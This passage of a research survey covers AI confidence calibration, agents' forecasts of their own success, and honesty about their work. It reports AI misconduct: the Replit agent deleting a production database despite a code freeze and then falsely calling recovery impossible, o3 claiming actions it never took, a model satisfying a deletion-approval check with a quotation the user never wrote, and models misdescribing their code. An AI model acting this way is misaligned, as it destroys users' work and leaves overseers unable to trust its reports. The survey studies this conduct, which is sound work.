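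In the study that recalibrated the ratings, Kumaran and colleagues also repeated the 1,000 questions with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only slightly higher than when it had to answer every question (69.1% compared with 63.7%).

The answer probabilities from the first round predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. Their effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction for all four models, although it was worse than the answer probabilities at identifying errors.

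To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward higher or lower confidence. It declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest, compared with about 28% without steering. This is strong evidence that the steering direction controls abstention, but the result is less surprising given how the researchers built that direction. They compared cases where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than declining with cases where the two probabilities were closer, so the direction already partly measured the tendency to decline. The experiment also steered the probabilities of the options, not the confidence a user would read.

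Models did not follow instructions about confidence literally. The researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a threshold. With the threshold set at about 46%, it had a 50% chance of declining even when its calibrated answer probability was 80%. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to the same instructions until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best. An assistant told to "answer only if you're at least 80% sure" may therefore apply a very different threshold.

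**Willingness to commit.** Kumaran asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The main measure was a gap between two AUROCs:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that stated confidence predicts what the model will do with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The gap averaged +0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for answer probabilities. It was similar in size for models with and without reasoning.

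Stated confidence would predict a model's decisions somewhat better than its correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness, because the model could commit to every answer whose estimate was above a fixed cutoff. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could explain, using the models without reasoning. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). A probe of Gemma 4 31B's activations showed a similar pattern. Right after the answer, before the model had been offered a choice, the probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but the correctness of its answer with an AUROC of only 0.66.

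Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, but the experiments don't clearly separate this from an honest but consistently mistaken estimate of whether the answer is correct. The two would look much the same. If a model misjudges a wrong answer as convincing, it will state high confidence and also choose to give the answer to the user, so the misjudgment will predict the decision to answer but not whether the answer is correct.

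The two explanations have similar consequences for users. If an assistant says it is 90% sure and then stands by its answer when asked again, the second reply is weak confirmation, because both replies probably come from the same judgment. On this reading, the three studies are also consistent with each other. A model evaluates its answer using more than word probabilities, and the evaluation influences what the model does next, but much of what the evaluation adds to those probabilities has little to do with whether the answer is right.

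### How faithfully reasoning models put doubt into words

Most assistants express doubt in words rather than percentages. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured whether the wording in a model's reasoning matches its internal confidence. They split each chain of reasoning into steps and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how decisive each step sounded from 0 to 1. Its ratings of short texts correlated closely with human ratings (r = 0.88).

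The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways:

- One used the probabilities of the words in each step.
- One combined word probabilities with activations and carried doubt from earlier steps forward.
- One had the model rewrite the step ten times from the same starting point and counted how many versions agreed with the original.

The faithfulness of a step is 1 minus the difference between how decisive it sounds, $D$, and the internal confidence, $C$:

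$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Average scores for the two main models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.79. A score of 0.75 means that the confidence expressed in a model's wording differed from its internal confidence by 25 points on average.

Faithfulness differs from calibration because its formula doesn't include whether the answer is right, so a model can score well and still be overconfident. On a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B was right only 6% of the time, but its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68. It still scored 0.79 for faithfulness by the first method because its word probabilities were high too.

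The three methods of estimating internal confidence also disagreed. Over whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence based on rewriting. This is a problem for developers who try to match a model's wording to its internal confidence, because the result depends on which estimate they choose.

Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of reasoning. The table shows the results on graduate-level questions, using the second estimate of internal confidence.

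| | Decisiveness of wording | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After the training, the models wrote more hesitations and corrections, but their internal confidence rose slightly. They may have learned phrases such as "wait, let me check" as a style of writing. Prompts that asked for faithful expressions of doubt raised accuracy in some cases but left faithfulness about the same.

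All of these are open-weight models, and the comparison in the table uses small ones. Commercial models may behave differently, but outsiders can't check their activations.

### Choosing words for a known probability

A model with an accurate estimate still has to put it into the right words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested this step separately in July 2026. Nine models received 100 numbers representing another system's predictions, for example of a flood. They chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was.

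Six of the nine models scored above 0.8 out of 1 for consistently choosing the same likelihood phrase when given the same input again, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1. The calibration score measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases that a model never used. GPT-5.4 had the highest calibration score for likelihood, 0.96, followed by two open models, Qwen3-32B with 0.78 and Qwen3-4B with 0.70.

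GPT-5.4's phrases were also close to the meanings experts give them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound more likely than they were. Telling the models the most likely value did not improve their choices, so the difficulty was in choosing the phrase rather than summarizing the numbers.

No model scored above 0.40 for describing how certain a prediction was, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. These low scores may be partly unfair, because models lost points for leaving out the phrase "completely uncertain", which a sensible writer might never use for these predictions. Even the most spread-out predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

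These tests gave the models a probability to describe, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 can judge how likely its own answers are to be right. They suggest that when it expresses too much or too little confidence in an answer, the cause is more likely a poor estimate than trouble putting the estimate into words. The small open models often have both problems, so better estimates alone would not make their hedges reliable.

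## Coding models asked whether they would succeed

A confidence figure on a finished answer helps a user decide whether to accept it. Someone using a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, must first decide whether to give it the job. If the agent overestimates its chances of success, the user may hand over work it can't do and then have to find the mistakes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on how confident models are, before attempting a task, that they will succeed. They tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

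### Forecasts for 1,140 Python tasks

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each require a short Python program. The researchers showed a model each task and asked how likely it was to solve the task in one attempt, without letting it try. They warned in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate run, the model wrote the program.

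The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it. Otherwise a model could have solved the task there first and reported on the result instead of forecasting it.

Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to tell the tasks apart better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. But the weaker Claude models were poor at telling tasks apart, and most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

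### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine job offers in a row. Each job was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined each offer. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation, and the model had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

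The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with a few substitutions for the two newest models. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so exactly half of the contracts were solvable. On average, a model would make nothing by accepting every contract or declining every one, and $4.50 per sequence by accepting only the solvable ones.

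If $p$ is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting a contract is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1$$

If a model estimates an 80% chance of success, its expected profit is 60 cents per contract, or $5.40 from nine. If the true chance is 50%, it makes nothing on average. With these stakes, overconfidence only costs the model the profit it could have made by choosing better. If a failure cost $3 instead, accepting a contract would be profitable on average only when the chance of success was above 75%. A model with an 80% estimate would still accept, for an expected gain of 20 cents per contract, but at a true chance of 50% it would lose an average of $1 per contract.

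Real forecasts vary from task to task, so a model can earn more just by being more selective about which contracts it accepts. Suppose its forecasts average 80%, with 90% for half of the contracts and 70% for the rest, but it solves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second.

| Rule for accepting | Contracts accepted, of 9 | Profit the model expects | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast above 50% | 9 | $5.40 | $0 |
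| Forecast above 80% | 4.5 | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Perfect foresight | 4.5 | $4.50 | $4.50 |

Switching from the first rule to the second earns an extra $1.80 with the same forecasts, which are 20 to 40 points too high and have an AUROC of 0.70.

### Some models declined more work without predicting better

The models that learned from failure improved mostly in this way. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its forecasts fell only slightly and got no better at identifying the tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and still made almost no profit.

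The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, though their discrimination improved only slightly. Models with greater general ability did not always do better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50% through the ninth contract.

After a few failures, some models were much more careful about which jobs they accepted, but their stated confidence was still too high. A user who saw only the percentages would have missed most of this improvement. An agent's decision to take or decline a job may therefore be more informative than the confidence it states.

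Barkan and colleagues also examined how the models decided. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its forecast was above a certain threshold, which could depend on its profit so far. The researchers used the thresholds to estimate $u(w)$, the value a model places on having a total profit of $w$ dollars. At the threshold $p_T$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

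A threshold of 75%, for example, means that losing a dollar matters three times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the problem was the models' forecasts, and that their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts.

The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. Each model stated its forecast and decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. The researchers also point out that every model's estimated $u(w)$ rises with profit, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0% and 100%. A model that appears risk-averse may instead be setting a high bar because its earlier forecasts were too high, or because the instructions told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about.

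### Forecasts during longer jobs

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-benchVerified. For each problem, the agent had to find and fix the fault in an existing code base. It could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agent that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not whether it solved the problem.

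All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten model configurations, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first tool call.

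The Sonnet models first got better at distinguishing problems they would solve from problems they would not, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence initially rose faster on the problems they would solve, but their confidence on the others eventually caught up. For a user, an agent's growing confidence late in a long job is therefore probably poor evidence that the job is going well.

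Reasoning did not help. Models that could reason before answering, including o1 and Sonnet 4.5, were no better at forecasting than those that couldn't.

### What newer models do

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the record of a partly finished attempt.

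| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast, 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average forecast, 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average forecast, 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, 25% of the way through | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
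| AUROC, 75% of the way through | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The models' confidence fell as they worked, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen. This is possibly because these copies were reviewing someone else's attempt, with instructions to look for signs of confusion. The models are also newer and the problems harder.

Claude Opus 4.5 even became underconfident, but its forecasts fell at least as much on problems it solved as on those it failed. Kaddour and colleagues call this doubt uninformative. That description fits GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 better than Gemini 3 Pro, whose AUROC rose, although 100 problems are too few to be sure of such changes. Gemini's forecasts before starting averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of the problems.

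Models were still overconfident in autumn 2026, at least those with open weights. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three such models to predict their success at command-line tasks such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 22 to 24 points for the small Tmax-9B and 38 to 41 points for the similarly sized Qwen3.5-9B.

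In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their finished coding work by about 20 points on average, while the newer Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own. Outside coding, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its forecasts helped rank the 87 problems in the final analysis but were badly wrong as probabilities.

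In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of succeeding at one job involving a login system. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The estimate was reasonable for GLM-5.2 but far too high for Qwen3.5-9B, which could happen if both models were judging how hard the job looked rather than their own ability.

### Whether the forecasts are about the model itself

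The contract experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Every model had solved all the tasks classed as solvable and failed all those classed as unsolvable. A model could therefore have made perfect choices by judging how hard each task was for AI in general, without any information about its own abilities.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested the difference directly in *Strangers to Themselves*. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often models did things such as flatter users, discriminate, lie under pressure and answer exam questions correctly. One evaluation measured, for each school subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The twelve model configurations came from six developers and included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, both with and without reasoning.

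The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates and compared the answers with its actual behavior. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The last column covers only the exam questions, the evaluation most similar to the coding forecasts.

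| Basis for the prediction | All evaluations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.62 |
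| Other models' actual behavior, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The averages in the last two rows have an advantage because combining several models cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison is between each model's predictions and the behavior of individual models. The correlation was almost the same whether the predictions were compared with the model's own behavior (0.27) or another model's (0.25).

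The exam gave models little chance to show self-knowledge, because they mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam scores was specific to a model. Two evaluations of whether agents follow policies are more informative, because models differ a lot on them. Models predicted their own behavior on these evaluations somewhat better when given the exact questions than when asked about AI in general (0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02). But the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well (0.24 and 0.21).

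Asking models about themselves did make their answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. They also predicted higher exam scores for themselves. A similar bias may contribute to the overconfidence in the coding experiments, though nobody has tested this. Users might get a less inflated answer by asking how often AI agents in general succeed at this kind of job.

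*Strangers to Themselves* is mostly about conduct, but Moran and Whiting (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ability in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models whether they could solve problems in six sets, including law, mathematics and scientific programming. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for differences in overall ability. Reasoning models appeared to be an exception in mathematics because they were trying to solve the problem before saying whether they could. Barkan and colleagues had turned off reasoning to prevent this.

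Giving a model its past results may help, but the benefit seems to come from the record itself. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers showed 26 models that interpret images a record of earlier answers. When the researchers secretly substituted another model's record, every model's forecast moved toward that record, by 5.4 points for each 10-point difference between the two records. Even when the researchers told the models how many answers were right, most of the forecasts that missed this figure were too high.

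*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* reports more positive evidence that recent leading models have some ability to judge their confidence in their own knowledge and act on it. This is compatible with the other results, because a good general sense of difficulty can also lead to sensible decisions.

### Asked for a question they would get wrong

A model that knows its own weaknesses should be able to come up with a question it would fail. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked each of 15 models to write a multiple-choice question it would probably get wrong, give the correct answer and explain why it might miss the question.

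Nearly all the models wrote factual questions they could answer. A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France and wrote that it might choose Berlin. Larger models wrote harder questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's question was about the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about which fruit is not botanically a berry. Both models gave convincing explanations of why they would fail, then answered correctly.

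The task is harder than it sounds, because a model that can supply the correct answer usually knows it. A model could get around this by, for example, multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for a digit of one of them, since multiplying is much easier than factoring the product. No model found such a solution. The test therefore measures ingenuity as well as self-knowledge, so failing it doesn't prove that a model knows nothing about its limits.

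In one of the benchmark's main tests, models ranked sets of four exam questions by how hard they would find them. The benchmark measured difficulty by whether a model answered correctly and how much text it needed. Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the SWE-bench experiment, reasoning models did no better than others. In another test, models predicted whether they would refuse a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Most models erred by predicting they would refuse requests that they then answered.

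Claims about ability can also depend on how a task is worded. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write science and engineering tasks that the models were sure they could do. The researchers then changed the terminology, translated the instructions and altered the numbers by about 15%. After these changes, the models called 46% to 79% of the tasks infeasible.

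Kale and Nadadur attribute this to memorized solutions, but the changes may have made some tasks unsolvable, and the models would have been right to decline those. Altering numbers at random can easily break a problem, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the tasks by hand.

### Training models to predict their own success

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict the behavior in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described the models as they were before training. Training on overall rates did not help a model predict its rate when it saw the exact questions, and the gains did not transfer broadly from one evaluation to another.

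Predicting success on a single problem may be easier to teach. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open-weight models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. They compared fine-tuning on the correct choices with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own choices and receives a reward for the right ones.

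Fine-tuning on the bare choices left the models with only about a third of their mathematical ability on average. After reinforcement learning, they kept all of it and usually chose better. The skill also carried over to other subjects and problem sets the researchers tested.

One of these models, Qwen3-4B, made the right choice on 87.8% of mathematics problems, but always choosing to solve would have scored almost as well, because the model could solve more than 80% of them. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether one model's choices would have suited another model equally well. The training may have taught a better sense of which problems are hard for small models in general, which would still be useful for deciding when to ask for help.

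*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives some idea of what such training teaches. Hathidara rewarded a small model for accurate forecasts at each step of household tasks in a text-based game, and the model's calibration error fell from 42 points to less than 12. From the first step, the model could recognize which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had much more trouble telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

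## A coding agent that wrongly said deleted data could not be restored

The coding models in those experiments usually overestimated what they could do. An agent can also wrongly tell a user that something is impossible. A widely reported case from July 2025 involved Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses.

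### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin was using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts, and he posted about the project on X as he went. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin's posts and the news reports give this sequence:

- On July 17, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". TechTarget quotes his complaint that it covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports.
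- Lemkin ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should make no more changes. It then deleted the app's live, or "production", database. Fortune put the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.
- On July 18, Lemkin posted the agent's replies. It admitted running commands without permission and said it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty.
- The agent also told him that rollback, a Replit feature that returns an app to an earlier saved version, did not work for databases. It added that it had destroyed every version of the data.
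- Lemkin then found that the rollback did work. "It turns out Replit was wrong," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced.
- On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit had begun separating development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

### What Replit confirmed

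Most of the details come from Lemkin. He did not publish his exact prompts or the whole exchange, as The Stack points out, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze instruction or what he asked about recovery. The table compares his account with Replit's.

| | Lemkin's account | Replit's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent delete production data? | Yes | Yes, according to Masad's post |
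| Did it ignore a freeze? | Yes | Masad acknowledged the complaint and promised a planning mode |
| Did it wrongly call recovery impossible? | Yes | Yes, because of a "hallucination", according to SFist |
| How did the data come back? | Through the rollback | From a backup, according to SFist |

Reports also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while an interview article about Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both may be right, since Masad described the backups as a "one-click restore" and Lemkin may have run the restore himself.

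Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. The Stack quotes a quick-start guide in which rollback covers "any database changes". The guide also describes rollback as affecting the development environment, but the distinction between development and production databases probably made little difference at the time, because Replit separated them only after the incident.

The agent's apology was also unreliable, and its apologetic tone was no sign that the details were right. The agent said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but the data was recoverable and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, although he may have spent longer collecting the contacts.

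One incident shows that an agent can make this mistake, but not how often agents make it. An agent that correctly explained how to restore a database would not have made the news.

### Why a false "I can't" is hard to catch

Accepting a false statement about what is possible is overreliance, even when the statement sounds modest. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have abandoned data he could recover. A false "I can't" is harder to discover than a false "I can" because a user who believes it never attempts the task, so there is no result to expose the error.

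Trying a rollback often takes little time compared with what it might save. If rebuilding a database would take 40 hours and trying a rollback takes 10 minutes, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds 10 / 2,400, or about 0.4%. This calculation ignores the risks of the rollback. Replit's rollback discards everything done since the saved version, so a careful user would first copy any later work.

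Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent instead of relying on what it said about the database. Reading the documentation or trying to restore the data would be a better check than asking the agent again.

Lemkin could reasonably expect a correct answer when he asked the product's own assistant about the product, although The Stack suggests he should have read the manual. The tribunal in the Air Canada case likewise held the company responsible for what its chatbot said.

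### How an agent can misdescribe the product around it

Calling the agent's error a "hallucination" does not explain it. One likely cause is that the agent had no reliable information about the rollback feature. Replit built that feature, while Anthropic trained the models. A model can learn about such a feature from its training data, from a system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation), or by looking it up during the session.

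Training data may be older than Replit's rollback feature or describe other products. In many software projects, undoing code changes does not restore deleted records, so "Rollback won't restore the database" is a plausible guess about software in general, but it was wrong about Replit.

The agent also had little chance to learn from experience. According to the quick-start guide, a rollback reverts the conversation with the AI along with the app, so after a successful rollback, the agent's copy of the conversation would contain no sign of it.

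Replit's features also change. Its 2026 documentation mentions checkpoint rollback for development databases and describes scheduled backups that users can restore for production. A model that had learned the 2025 guide might now make the opposite mistake and wrongly state that a rollback would recover production data.

An agent may also lack a tool that the user has. If only the user can start a rollback, the agent can truthfully say "I can't restore this" but not "this can't be restored." Developers could reduce such errors by listing the recovery options in the system prompt, or by having the agent check the documentation before it says that something is impossible.

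### Claims about work the model did not do

Models also claim abilities they lack and actions they never took. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had finished tasks when it hadn't. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.)

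To reduce this behavior, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access that the model didn't have, some browsing tools returned errors, and some questions referred to a missing image. The table shows how often o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive replies in tests of the same kinds. OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

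| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that have no proper answer, for example because information is missing. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of them and o3 on 44%. Part of the improvement in the table may therefore be specific to the situations GPT-5 was trained on.

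None of these four tests can detect a false "I can't". A model that called every task impossible would get a perfect score on all of them. Rewarding a model for saying it can't do a task could make that error more common, so developers also need to check how often the model gives up on tasks it could complete.

OpenAI also used an automated monitor to read the models' reasoning in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. It would probably miss a mistake like the Replit agent's if the same mistake appeared in the model's reasoning.

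### Similar tests in 2026

Newer models do better on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers coding tasks in which a model might falsely claim that it completed an action, had access to a tool or checked its work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions against it that its products include, so the results don't estimate how often the models mislead people in everyday use.

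OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model to undo its own changes after long jobs while leaving the user's work alone, a skill closer to what Lemkin needed. OpenAI found that the model did this much better than earlier models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, records how often the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done during training. This happened in 0.18% of episodes, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic's classifier flagged only clear-cut cases.

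Such rates depend heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0.46% in Anthropic's training episodes. But Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on an earlier Anthropic system card, gives Sonnet 4.6's rate of dishonest code summaries as 65.2% and the newer Claude Fable 5's as 4.6%.

In its internal monitoring, Anthropic also found a case that resembles the Replit incident. A safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic saw the model work around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

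Fable 5.1 is more honest in some respects but not all. It was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to make false statements, if it judged the statements fairly harmless. This matters for self-descriptions because companies use system prompts to tell a model about their product.

### Code that doesn't do what the model says it does

A broken search tool leaves an error message in the log, but a program that answers the wrong question can still run properly, so the problem is harder to notice. Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether models describe such programs accurately in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* They asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write programs that predict outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

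In the child-welfare task, hotline workers need to know how likely someone is to report a child again if the workers don't investigate. But past records include children whose families were investigated and perhaps helped. Suppose workers investigated half of a group of similar cases, and new reports followed in 10% of those and 30% of the rest. A program trained on all the records would predict a 20% risk, although the risk without an investigation is 30%. One solution is to train it only on cases that nobody investigated.

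Zhang and Coston called a response misleading if it said its code estimated the intended outcome when the code didn't, or if it described the code inaccurately. They tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some prompts gave no guidance on the problem. Three "context" prompts explained in plain language how past decisions affect outcomes and how people would use the predictions.

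| Misleading responses | Initial models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.8% (20 of 529) | 1.1% (5 of 450) |
| Context prompts | 8.1% (131 of 1,619) | 0.15% (2 of 1,350) |

The drop from 8.1% to 0.15% mostly reflects better programming. With the context prompts, the newer models wrote suitable code in all but 5 of their 1,350 responses, so they had few failures to misdescribe. The prompts without guidance allow a better comparison, because both sets of models often wrote unsuitable code. Going by the published figures, at most 4% of the initial models' unsuitable programs came with a misleading claim, compared with at most 2% of the newer models'. This suggests some improvement in honesty, but the comparison is based on only 25 misleading responses.

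The initial models made more false claims when the prompt explained more. With the context prompts, they claimed that about 22% of their unsuitable programs estimated the intended outcome. They were probably repeating the goal from the prompt as a description of what they had done. So when a user states a goal clearly, the same words in the reply are not evidence that the code achieves it.

Many unsuitable programs came with an accurate warning. Without guidance, the newer models gave 167 responses that described the problem but didn't solve it in the code. Of these, 109 included a statement that the program did not predict what would happen without an intervention. An analyst who read the warning would know not to use the program for that purpose.

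Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models tested, graded the responses, and an author checked a sample of its grades. Zhang and Coston did not test whether the false claims misled anyone, but they cite an Anthropic experiment in which expert analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about methods, such as which outcome to measure.

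## Rewarding a model for accurate statements of confidence

GPT-5 made fewer false claims than o3 after OpenAI rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. Developers can reward statements of confidence in a similar way, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most common kinds of training, has tended to discourage models from expressing doubt. In this method, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly, so if hedged replies get low scores, it learns not to hedge.

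### How preference training penalizes doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities, with replies that used 30 common phrases. The model gave plain statements such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones such as "Perhaps it's" −1.86.

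The raters whose choices trained this reward model also disfavored hedges, but only slightly. In the training data, 5.02% of the replies they rejected contained a hedge, compared with 4.47% of those they chose. Zhou and colleagues call this a bias against uncertainty, but the replies differed in more than hedging, and the hedged ones may have been worse. When the researchers gave exam questions to nine models available in 2023, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. So a rater who cared only about accuracy would also have chosen fewer hedged replies.

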